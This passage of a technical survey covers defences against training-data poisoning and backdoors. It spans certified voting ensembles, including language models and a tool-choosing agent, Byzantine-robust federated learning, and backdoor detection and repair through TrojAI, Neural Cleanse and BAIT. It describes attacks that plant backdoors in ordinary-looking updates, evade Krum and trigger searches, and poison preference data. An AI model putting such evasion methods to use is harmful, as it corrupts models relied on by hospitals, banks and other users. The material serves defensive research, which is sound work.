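Recent proofs tolerate more bad records, mostly by assuming that the attacker can do less. The voting proof assumes that a single false label is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an attacker would actually have to change to flip each model, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the combined vote. On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified pictures were safe against 219 false labels with 10 models, and against 173 with 1,000 models of the same kind.

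The figure of 219 is lower than the 392 false labels that Levine and Feizi covered in 2020, counted over all test pictures, but a developer can now get a guarantee of that order from 10 models instead of 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model trained on all the data, and some of its answers were safe against up to 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the dataset. To make the calculation possible, they limited how closely the model fits its labels, which can reduce accuracy, though they describe its performance as competitive. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so it is approximate for real ones.

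Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine voting with noise, an approach that researchers first used against altered inputs. They train thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data with noise added to the images. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the attacker could alter 2% of the training images, about 260 of them, and also put a trigger on the test image. More than 45% of test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could guarantee almost none once the attacker altered more than 0.5% of the training images.

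However, the total change to each image had to be tiny, at most equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A yellow square on a stop sign would far exceed that limit. In a test with all ten digits and no trigger, doubling the limit removed nearly all of the benefit of the noise. The task also has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, although without any guarantee. For the ten-digit set, Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models.

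Another approach follows a single model through training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes how to calculate limits on how much poisoning could have affected the model by the end of training. The limits are sound, but the method may fail to certify answers that are in fact safe. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that limits of this kind can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

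Results are poor for networks that learn from links between records, such as the links a bank might draw between cards, shops and accounts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports hardly any usable guarantee against even one change when an attacker can alter both labels and links. Labels and links were so sparse that the researchers could usually split the data among only about 10 models.

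### Language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so if an attacker changes an early token, a guarantee about a later one no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoid this by having the models vote on each token before any of them goes on to the next. They also calculate a second guarantee, the number of changes an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful output. This number is often larger, because an attacker needs more votes to make a specific unlikely answer win than to make the current winner lose.

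Researchers tested this approach on an AI agent that chooses which software tool to use. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a model with about a billion parameters, so each copy learned from 100. For the median test request, an attacker would have needed at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning.

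Running all 500 copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers of each copy made answering about six times faster, because the copies could share the earlier layers. But it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 changes.

The guarantees are much weaker for longer text. In another experiment, 20 models learned from people's judgements of which answer was better. The vote of the smallest models guaranteed that one change to the data could not alter, on average, the first six tokens of an answer. With nine changes, the guarantee covered an average of only half a token.

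Both experiments protect only the data used after pretraining. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted there would be in every copy. Splitting the pretraining text would greatly reduce accuracy. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Divided among 500 models, that would be 520 million tokens each, less than a twentieth of what their smallest model was trained on.

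### Whether the proofs cover enough records to matter

Critics usually object that these guarantees cover too few changes. The guarantee for a vote of 50 models covered 9 arbitrary changes to the training data on CIFAR-10 and 20 on traffic signs. An insider with a script can alter a thousand files, and 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. On realistic tasks, the guarantees that cover hundreds of changes apply only to false labels or to fine-tuning.

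The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs $n$ records to do a task well and the dataset has $N$, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ planted records. A hospital with 5,000 X-rays and a task that takes 500 to learn could then withstand at most about ten. If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and larger guarantees would have to come from more data or from models that learn from fewer examples. The results above fit that pattern, since the largest guarantees come from easy tasks such as reading digits, or from models that had already learned general features from other data.

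A proof is the only assurance here that doesn't depend on the attack method. Filters and trimming have both failed against attackers who made their planted records look ordinary, but a vote of 160 to 60 withstands 49 changes of any kind. The proof also assumes the worst case, in which one planted record is enough to control a model, so voting can help even when the poisoning exceeds the guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than their guarantees cover, an attack promoting Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against a vote of 20 models.

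The objection holds for an insider who can change any number of records, but not for attackers who can change only a limited number. If the hospital lets each person supply at most 20 training labels, a guarantee against 20 false labels covers any insider who acts alone and can change only their own labels. A bank can estimate how many purchases a gang could afford to make. The defender should take the number from the threat model and measure what share of test inputs the guarantee covers against that many false records. To withstand 50 false labels, for instance, the hospital would need at least 100 models, each with the labels of only 50 X-rays, and with exactly 100 models, all of them would have to agree.

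The vote also gives a separate number for each X-ray, so the hospital can send those with close votes to a radiologist. A large lead shows only that an answer is stable, since the models may all be wrong for reasons unrelated to an attack. If an outside firm trains the models, it can put the same backdoor in all of them.

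## Training one model across several institutions

More data would strengthen most of the defences in the last section. Other hospitals have that data, but privacy rules and contracts often stop them from sending X-rays to a common archive. Federated learning lets several institutions train one model while each keeps its own records. However, every participant can change the shared model, and nobody else can look at the records behind a change.

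### How a round works

A central server runs the training in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to every participant.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each participant sends back an update, which lists how much every parameter changed.
4. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

The usual way to combine updates is to average them. If $w_t$ holds the parameters at the start of round $t$, and $u_i$ is the update from participant $i$ of $n$, then

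$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

Many systems give more weight to participants that report more records. If the server does not check these counts, a dishonest participant can gain influence by overstating its own.

Hospitals use the method because patients may be numerous but their records are scattered across many health systems, as Boutros points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (2026). Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a network run by the company Apheris that covers more than 50,000 patients at several hospitals. In January 2026 Taiwan's health ministry launched a national platform after a trial with 16 hospitals. The ministry's server combines the updates, according to the United Daily News' *衛福部啟動跨國聯邦學習平台* (2026). Nearly 100 regional hospitals could join, the Liberty Times' *衛福部拚AI模式開發* (2026)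 reports.

Banks want to catch fraud that no single bank can see in full because the money passes through several. Swift (2025), which runs the messaging network for international payments, tested a shared model with 13 financial institutions. The model caught known frauds twice as effectively as one trained on a single institution's data, though all ten million transactions were artificial. Swift plans to use real transactions next. The New Indian Express' *NPCI Launches Pilot AI Model to Detect Fraud* (2025) reports a pilot by India's national payments body with four banks.

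Vehicle makers face tighter rules on moving data between countries, and sending so much of it is expensive and slow, according to AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning*. AI Sweden worked on these problems with Volvo Cars and the driving-software company Zenseact until March 2026. Vinnova's *DART2* (2026) describes another Swedish project, which runs until June 2027 and tests NVIDIA's federated-learning software for self-driving cars. Solooki, whose employer sells such systems, writes in *From Pilot to Production* that most transport projects are still pilots.

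Swift's and Deutsche Telekom's announcements describe how the data stay private, but not what happens if a participant sends a harmful update.

### How one participant can take over an average

Suppose five hospitals send updates, and for one parameter the values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 50. The mean is 54 ÷ 5 = 10.8, so the last hospital has moved the parameter about ten times as far as the other hospitals' updates would have. It can also set the mean to any value it chooses. The other four values add up to 4.0, so sending −9 would make the mean −1. An attacker who can predict roughly what the others will send can do this for every parameter and replace the shared model with their own.

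Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or a fault. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that no weighted average with fixed weights withstands even one such participant. The server therefore needs a way to combine updates so that a single extreme value can't move the result very far.

- **Median.** The server sorts the values for each parameter and takes the middle one. In the example that is 1.0.
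- **Trimmed mean.** The server drops the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With $b = 1$, it drops 0.9 and 50, and the mean of the other three is 1.03.
- **Krum.** The server looks at each update as a whole. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of dishonest participants it allows for, and uses only the update with the smallest total.

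With five hospitals and $f = 1$, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The total is 0.01 for each of the two updates of 1.0 ($0^2 + 0.1^2$), 0.02 each for 0.9 and 1.1, and about 4,792 for 50. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest total.

The table shows how many dishonest participants each rule can tolerate in groups the size of those in the example, the Swift trial and the Taiwanese trial.

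| Rule | Condition | Of 5 | Of 13 | Of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None tolerated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | $f < n/2$ | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | $f \le b$ and $2b < n$ | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Krum | $2f + 2 < n$ | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A method that "tolerates" dishonest participants limits how far they can move the result from the honest updates, but they may still be able to move it enough to do harm. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two dishonest ones send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so using the median moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

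### When honest hospitals differ

The median went wrong there because the honest values were spread out on both sides of zero. A formula for a slightly adapted version of Krum, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), shows how much the spread matters. If $x$ is the update that Krum picks, $S$ is the set of honest participants and $\bar{u}_S$ is their mean update, then

$$\|x-\bar{u}_S\|^2 \le 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i-\bar{u}_S\|^2$$

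The part after the dot is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. If all honest hospitals sent the same update, it would be zero and Krum would return exactly that update. The more the honest updates differ, the larger the error an attacker may be able to cause. The factor before the dot grows with the number of dishonest hospitals, from about 6.4 with one out of 16 to 27 with seven out of 16.

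An honest hospital's update can differ from the rest because its patients differ. Suppose the fifth hospital in the example is an honest children's hospital, and its update is 3.0 because children's chests look different on an X-ray. The mean is 1.4, but the median and Krum both return 1.0, the same result as if the children's hospital had sent nothing. A dishonest general hospital that sent 1.1 would stand out far less. If the children's hospital's update is ignored round after round, the shared model may never learn to read children's X-rays well.

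One remedy is to make the updates more similar before applying the rule. *ByzFL* (2025), which presents software for testing robust rules, includes a step that replaces each update with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours. With groups of four, the general hospitals' updates all become 1.0 and the children's hospital's becomes about 1.5. The spread is much smaller, but the median is still 1.0, so the children's hospital has no influence.

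*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng, Li and colleagues, which argues that the plain average withstands false labels better than robust aggregation rules do when participants' data differ.

Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) found a similar result in *FedTrident*, where they simulated vehicles that jointly train a model to classify road surfaces from images. Dishonest vehicles relabelled one class of their own images, for example "uneven" as "smooth". On a task that grades how slippery the road is, the attack succeeded 33.0% of the time with averaging and 69.3% with Krum. A likely reason is that each car sees only some roads and weather, so honest updates vary widely. When Krum picks a dishonest car's update, no honest updates dilute it.

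### Backdoors in ordinary-looking updates

An attacker can plant a backdoor without sending an extreme update. A dishonest hospital can train on its genuine X-rays along with some marked and mislabelled ones, so most of its update comes from the genuine images.

Manipulated updates can be hard to detect because neural networks have so many parameters. If two honest updates to a network with a million parameters differ by 0.01 in each, the distance between them is $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$. An update that matches an honest one except for 25 parameters, each changed by 1, is only $\sqrt{25} = 5$ away from it. Krum would therefore treat the altered update as closer than another honest hospital's. Taking the median of each parameter would exclude those 25 values, but not a small shift spread over many parameters.

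Vassilev and colleagues note that determined attackers get past robust aggregation rules by calculating harmful updates that stay within the rules' limits. They add that most backdoors fade if the dishonest participants don't take part regularly. This gives little protection to a group of hospitals that all take part in every round.

*Bypassing Krum* (2026) reports how well such an attack can work. The table sets its results beside those of Liu and Papadimitratos.

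| Task and attack | Rule | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road friction, no attack | Mean | 3.4% | 86.1% |
| Road friction, false labels | Mean | 33.0% | 80.5% |
| Road friction, false labels | Krum | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, backdoor, data differ mildly | Krum | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, backdoor, data differ strongly | Krum | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| Handwritten digits, backdoor | Krum | 99.95% | 99.0% |

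For road friction, accuracy in the last column is the share of all test images that the attacked model classified correctly. Even without an attack, the success rate is above zero because the model sometimes confuses the two classes. With false labels, Krum also reduced accuracy so much that testers would probably notice, while the backdoored models would pass an ordinary accuracy test.

Krum did well against a much cruder attack. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) describes tests of five attacks against four rules. Four participants jointly trained a model to predict the condition of aircraft engines. The researchers set Krum to tolerate one dishonest participant, although its original proof doesn't cover one in a group of four. When attackers multiplied their updates by −10, the prediction error rose to 84 under every rule except Krum, compared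 with about 17 to 26 in the tests where the model withstood the attack. The researchers also planted a backdoor in the part of the model that classifies faults, and a monitor did not detect it.

Newer defences do better against the attacks their designers tried. *FedGraph* (2026) reports tests on language models that several participants fine-tuned together. When the participants' data differed greatly and their updates were simply averaged, backdoors worked 61.8% of the time on average. Under a rule based on a graph of the updates, the average success rate was at most 2.4% in each of five settings, although one attack succeeded 12.1% of the time in one of them.

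Liu and Papadimitratos looked only at the parameters connected to the two classes under attack, where a false label has the clearest effect. Their system also rates each vehicle, excludes those with low ratings and removes their past contributions from the model. With one of the tested networks, it cut the attack success rate on the road-friction task to 2.8%, with an accuracy of 82.6%. Without any attack, the figures were 5.4% and 84.9%. Attackers who know these newer rules may find ways around them, as others did with Krum.

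### Hiding updates or inspecting them

All these rules require comparing individual updates, but updates can leak private data. Someone who sees a hospital's update can sometimes reconstruct images the hospital trained on. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the basic method, in which each pair of participants shares a random number that cancels out in the sum. Suppose two hospitals have updates of 1.0 and 50 and agree on the number 730. The first adds it and sends 731, and the second subtracts it and sends −680. Neither message reveals anything alone, but they add up to 51, as the real updates do. When every pair among the five hospitals does this, the server learns that the total is 54 and the mean is 10.8. It can't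 compute the median, run Krum or find out who sent 50.

*Giskard* (2026) describes the two aims as fundamentally in tension. Designers have proposed several compromises, and each has a cost.

Each hospital can add random noise to its update before the server sees it. But the noise makes honest updates differ more, which weakens the robust rules, as the Krum formula shows. *Giskard* cites proofs of limits on how much privacy, robustness and accuracy noise and robust rules can offer together.

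The server can receive totals for small groups of institutions and apply a robust rule to those totals. *DSFL* (2025) combines grouping with a second server. If 15 hospitals form five groups of three and the server takes the median of the group averages, one dishonest hospital can corrupt its whole group's average, so three dishonest hospitals in different groups can control the result. If the server received all 15 updates individually, the median would tolerate seven dishonest hospitals. Grouping also weakens privacy, because two members of a group can subtract their own updates from the total and learn the third member's update.

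Each hospital can split its update into two random-looking parts and send one to each of two servers. The servers then use a cryptographic calculation to compare the updates without either server seeing them. This takes more computing and communication than simple averaging, and the hospitals lose that privacy if the servers' operators share what they receive with each other.

A hospital can attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update does not exceed a set length. With a limit of 2 in the five-hospital example, the mean could not exceed 1.2. The limit does not stop a backdoor whose update fits within it.

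*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) reports that robust aggregation rules lowered accuracy when no participant was sending harmful updates, and sometimes made it easier for a participant to reconstruct others' data. Krum could make reconstruction easier because it applies one participant's update unchanged. Anyone who receives the model before and after the round can recover that update by subtracting one version from the other.

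### Decisions before the first round

The members of a consortium first have to agree on who may join and how the server checks each participant's identity. All the limits above are based on the number of participants, so an attacker who can register ten vehicles can submit ten updates. A ministry that works with 16 known hospitals can prevent this much more easily than a carmaker that accepts updates from any car on the road.

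The institutions also have to decide how many dishonest members to plan for. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) examines what happens when that estimate is too low or too high. If 16 hospitals use a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest value for each parameter, two colluding hospitals can defeat it. If the trimmed mean drops seven values at each end, only two per parameter remain, and the model ignores most of what the honest hospitals learned.

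The best way to choose the combining rule is to rehearse an attack. One member submits harmful updates to a test copy of the model, including a backdoor designed to evade the rule, while the others train normally. The consortium then measures the attack success rate and the accuracy at each institution separately, because an average over all 16 could hide a model that fails at the children's hospital.

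The choice between hiding and inspecting updates also affects what investigators can do later. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which one compromised hospital makes a shared model miss rare cancers. They estimate that detecting this would take more than a year, partly because nobody could tell where the errors came from. Signed copies of every update would let investigators trace the source, but someone has to store them securely, and privacy law may restrict who can examine them. If the members choose secure aggregation, they should agree in advance when, if ever, a hospital must reveal its past updates. In either case, the server should keep earlier versions of the model so that the consortium can restore one if needed.

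The participating hospitals need a procedure for suspending a member. They should ask about an unusual update before excluding the hospital that sent it, because that hospital may be the only one that treats children. Each hospital should keep some of its own labelled X-rays out of training, test every new version of the model on them, and have the right to refuse a version that does badly.

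## Testing and repairing a trained model that may hide a backdoor

A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier usually gets a model file and some accuracy figures, but no training data. It therefore can't screen the data, and it has no say in how the supplier trained the model. A valid signature identifies only the sender of the file. The hospital can still examine the model's parameters and run the model on images it chooses, and the two main tests for backdoors use these two kinds of access.

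Before either test, the team should compare the network's structure with the published design it is supposed to follow, because an attacker can build hidden behaviour into the structure. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, consider such changes fairly easy to find by inspection, but backdoors in the parameters are much harder to find.

### Looking for anomalies in the parameters

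Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the parameters, without running the model. One simple version uses only the last layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each label. If a trigger makes the model classify every kind of image as "speed limit", the row for that label has to respond to an unusually wide range of features and tends to have large positive weights. The team adds up each row and tests whether any total is an outlier.

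A more thorough version learns from models whose history is known:

1. Collect or train many models of the same design, some clean and some with planted backdoors.
2. For each layer, compute summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the largest singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its inputs.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by these figures.
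4. Compute the same figures for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

Researchers usually grade a test for backdoors by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks that do the same thing can store their weights in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing models avoids this problem. On traffic-sign models trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But on another set of models of the same network type, which shared a pretrained starting point, it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81. The positions of their weights already matched, so sorting discarded useful information.

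Once the classifier exists, checking another model takes little computation, but the team gets only a score, with no information about what the backdoor does. An attacker who knows the method can also adjust the weights so that they look ordinary.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. The team looks for a small change that forces one output on almost any input. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), an early method that many later ones build on, describes the change with a mask $m$, which sets how strongly each pixel is replaced, and a pattern $p$, which supplies the replacement. For a suspected target label $t$ and $n$ clean images, the search is

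$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i'),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_j m_j \qquad\text{where}\quad x_i'=(1-m)\,x_i+m\,p$$

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, and each mask value $m_j$ lies between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the altered images $x_i'$ get the label $t$. The second is small when the mask covers little of the picture, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search adjusts the mask and pattern while keeping the parameters $\Theta$ fixed at the values learned in training.

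1. Gather some clean images from every class.
2. Pick a label $t$ and start from a random mask and pattern.
3. Repeatedly make the small change to both that most lowers the formula's value.
4. Record the size of the final mask, and repeat for every other label.
5. Check whether one label needs a much smaller mask than the others.
6. Paste the pattern for that label onto new images and count how often it works.

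A patch the size of a Post-it note may be enough to make a backdoored model read every sign as a speed limit, while a clean model should need a large change. *Neural Cleanse* therefore estimates, for each label, the smallest area, or mask, that must be altered to make the model assign that label to every image. Suppose the masks for nine labels cover 12, 84, 91, 95, 100, 104, 110, 118 and 121 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by 1.48, the usual correction for normally distributed data, gives a unit of 14.8 pixels. *Neural Cleanse* treats a label as suspicious if its mask is more than 2 units below the median. The smallest mask is 88 pixels, or 5.9 units, below the median, so its label is suspicious. The largest is only 1.4 units above it.

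Searching every label in full takes a long time. K-Arm concentrates on labels whose masks are shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time by 62–99%. Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, take even longer to scan because the trigger could affect any object. Some existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, which ODSCAN reduced to a few hundred seconds.

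Text needs a different search because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those probabilities. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

Trigger inversion gives the team a pattern it can test, which is better evidence than a score. But the search is designed for triggers that are small and work in much the same way on every input. It can miss a trigger that changes the whole picture, such as a colour filter, unless the team searches for that type too. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can shape the model's response around the trigger so that step-by-step searches fail to find it.

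### Results from the TrojAI programme

The best evidence on both tests comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in 2019 and published the final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026. The programme concentrated on the hospital's situation, in which "a fully developed AI is available to end users" (IARPA, *TrojAI*).

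For each round, NIST and its partners prepared clean and backdoored models. They released some for developing detectors and kept the rest secret, split into a test set and a holdout set. Research teams submitted software, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection, so the teams couldn't examine the secret models by hand. In later rounds, NIST and its partners released fewer models for development, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

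The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic-sign classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
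| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Neither approach is best in every case. The February 2023 round used more varied data and network designs than the August 2022 round, and the performance of weight analysis fell the most. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which is a good reason to run both tests.

Weight analysis also worked less well on larger models, even with the same data and type of trigger. A large network can spread a backdoor over many changes, each too small to notice, especially if the task is easy and leaves much of the network unused. The decline may also be partly because larger models produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and often few were available.

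The perfect score on language models also needs qualifying. Reese and colleagues call the largest language models an unsolved problem, and the programme didn't study models with more than about seven billion parameters. In the April 2024 round, NIST also included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later tested four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, the same kind of change lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 for the median submission. A detector's record on strong backdoors isn't enough, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be content with a weaker one.

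Many detectors were fitted too closely to one round. Evaluators ran detectors from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other rounds. One team's entry did well in its own round and poorly in the other two, although the task was nearly the same. Another team's early entries scored very well on the released models and poorly on the secret ones. The teams did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had probably not learned the test set through repeated submissions. Moving a detector from images to text took substantial extra work.

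A hospital should test a backdoor detector itself rather than rely on its published AUC. It can plant backdoors in a few copies of a model similar to its own, then check whether the detector finds them and how often it flags unaltered copies.

### Natural backdoors in clean models

Some clean models trigger false alarms in many detectors. In nine of the first twelve TrojAI rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In the fifth round, this happened to 36 of 252 clean models.

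One possible reason is that a model can learn a shortcut from ordinary data. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An X-ray classifier could similarly rely on the metal marker that one hospital's technicians use. A pattern that exploits such a shortcut can act like a trigger even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan or natural vulnerability. In some rounds, the clean models that caused false alarms had also undergone stronger training against altered inputs than the others. The evaluators did not establish whether that training caused the false alarms.

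They checked how closely natural weaknesses resemble planted ones. They took clean and backdoored traffic-sign models from the September 2022 round and computed the most effective patch they could for each. On the backdoored models, some of the patches were close copies of the planted trigger. Apart from these, small patches on the sign never worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. A high success rate on new images therefore suggests a planted backdoor, at least for this kind of trigger.

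Another check, Ex-Ray, examines which neurons a recovered trigger affects. Suppose a pattern makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. If the pattern acts mostly on the neurons that normally distinguish those two signs, it is probably a natural feature rather than a backdoor. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17–41%.

Even a natural backdoor needs attention, because an attacker who finds it can use it. Knowing whether a backdoor is natural or planted helps a hospital decide whether to suspect its supplier, but either kind can cause the model to miss a patient's pneumonia.

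### Auditing language models

A chatbot has no short list of labels that a tester could try as the attacker's target. BAIT, which won TrojAI's language-model detection rounds, searches for the attacker's planned output instead of the trigger. It starts the model's answers to many ordinary prompts with the same candidate word and checks what the model would write next. After most words, the continuation depends on the prompt. If the model has learned to respond to a trigger with a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence may be enough to make the rest unusually likely, whatever the prompt. On 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger searches. It relies on the attacker wanting the model to produce a fixed piece of text.

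Some poisoned models have no separate trigger. An attacker might make a model mention a certain place whenever someone asks for a poem, so the task itself sets off the behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes an audit for such cases that requires access to the outputs of the suspect model and of the base model it was fine-tuned from, but not to their parameters.

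1. The auditor gives both models the same prompts, 4,229 in all, from 141 kinds of task.
2. For each task, software measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ.
3. It keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. Honest fine-tuning changes a model too, so this alone proves nothing.
4. Both models then write several answers to each prompt in those three tasks.
5. The software looks for phrases of up to six words that recur in the suspect model's answers but never appear in the base model's. A phrase counts only if it also contains a word that isn't in the prompt.
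6. If one such phrase turns up in at least 60% of the answers to a task, the audit reports poisoning.

In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit detected 64 of the 108, including 49 of the 53 models in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time and 15 of the other 55. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

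The audit is good at finding strong attacks but poor at finding weak ones, partly because of the 60% threshold. It also depends on the list of tasks including the one under attack. It would probably miss an attack that slants the output subtly, with no repeated wording. It would probably also miss an attack that poisoned the base model, because both models would then repeat the same phrase.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

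If a test finds a backdoor, the simplest repair to try is fine-tuning the model on clean, correctly labelled records. These don't contain the trigger, so the training doesn't directly penalise the hidden behaviour. The behaviour may fade as the parameters change, or it may survive, as it partly did in Gu and colleagues' Swedish-sign network. Fine-tuning works better if the team can recover the trigger and add it to correctly labelled records. In one set of tests on text models, using recovered triggers cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

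To prune a model, the team runs clean inputs through it, deletes the neurons that hardly respond and usually fine-tunes the rest. Pruning works when the backdoor has its own neurons, but not well when it shares them with the ordinary task, because deleting shared neurons damages both.

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another. In a common version, the team fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model to serve as the teacher, then trains the original, the student, to match the teacher's internal responses on clean inputs. The team hopes the student will keep the useful behaviour but lose the response to the trigger. One such method needs only 5% of the clean training data.

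TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{Q_1}{Q_0}$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are the clean accuracies. A repair that cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For clean models, which have no attack to remove, only the second fraction counts. In a round on traffic-sign models, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. It left the attack working 24% of the time and the clean models only 51% accurate. The best result for language models on a leaderboard from late 2024 was also 0.52.

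NIST could calculate $A_1$ because it had planted the triggers. A hospital can measure it only for a trigger it has recovered, which may be an imperfect copy of the real one, and the model may have others. If the recovered trigger stops working after a repair, the hospital still knows little about whether the original or any other trigger works. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem and that some weakness may persist after any of these repairs.

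The same repair can also work with one group's setup and fail with another's. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers to remove a simple patch backdoor. The attack success rate fell to 5% or less in all 11 models when they used a standard benchmark's software, but in one of eight when they used their own training setup.

### What a repair really costs

Researchers usually report the harm a repair does as the drop in accuracy on clean data. Xu and colleagues argue that this drop combines the effect of the poisoning with the effect the repair would have on any model. To separate the two, they train a twin of the poisoned model with the same settings and random numbers but the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They apply the same repair to the twin and call its loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container on a scale. For technical reasons,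 most of the twins were trained with up to ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor.

In one comparison, fine-tuning lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by 2.10 percentage points and that of their unpoisoned twins by only 0.13, so ordinary damage from fine-tuning explains little of the poisoned models' loss. With I-BAU, a repair that makes the model unlearn patterns that act like triggers, the twins lost 5.70 points, more than the total loss reported for the poisoned models. The differences between the poisoned models' losses and their twins' still don't measure how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor, because the poisoned models were about two points less accurate than their twins before the repair.

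A repair can even appear to improve a model. Developers normally make smaller adjustments towards the end of training, which lets the model settle. The benchmark's settings omitted this reduction for three of its sixteen attacks. Xu and colleagues changed only this setting and measured the average effect on the twins of three repairs: fine-tuning, pruning with fine-tuning, and distillation. WaNet, one of the three attacks, warps the image slightly, and BadNets pastes a patch on it.

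| Training of the twin | WaNet settings | BadNets settings |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustments stay the same size | Gains 1.84 points | Gains 2.08 points |
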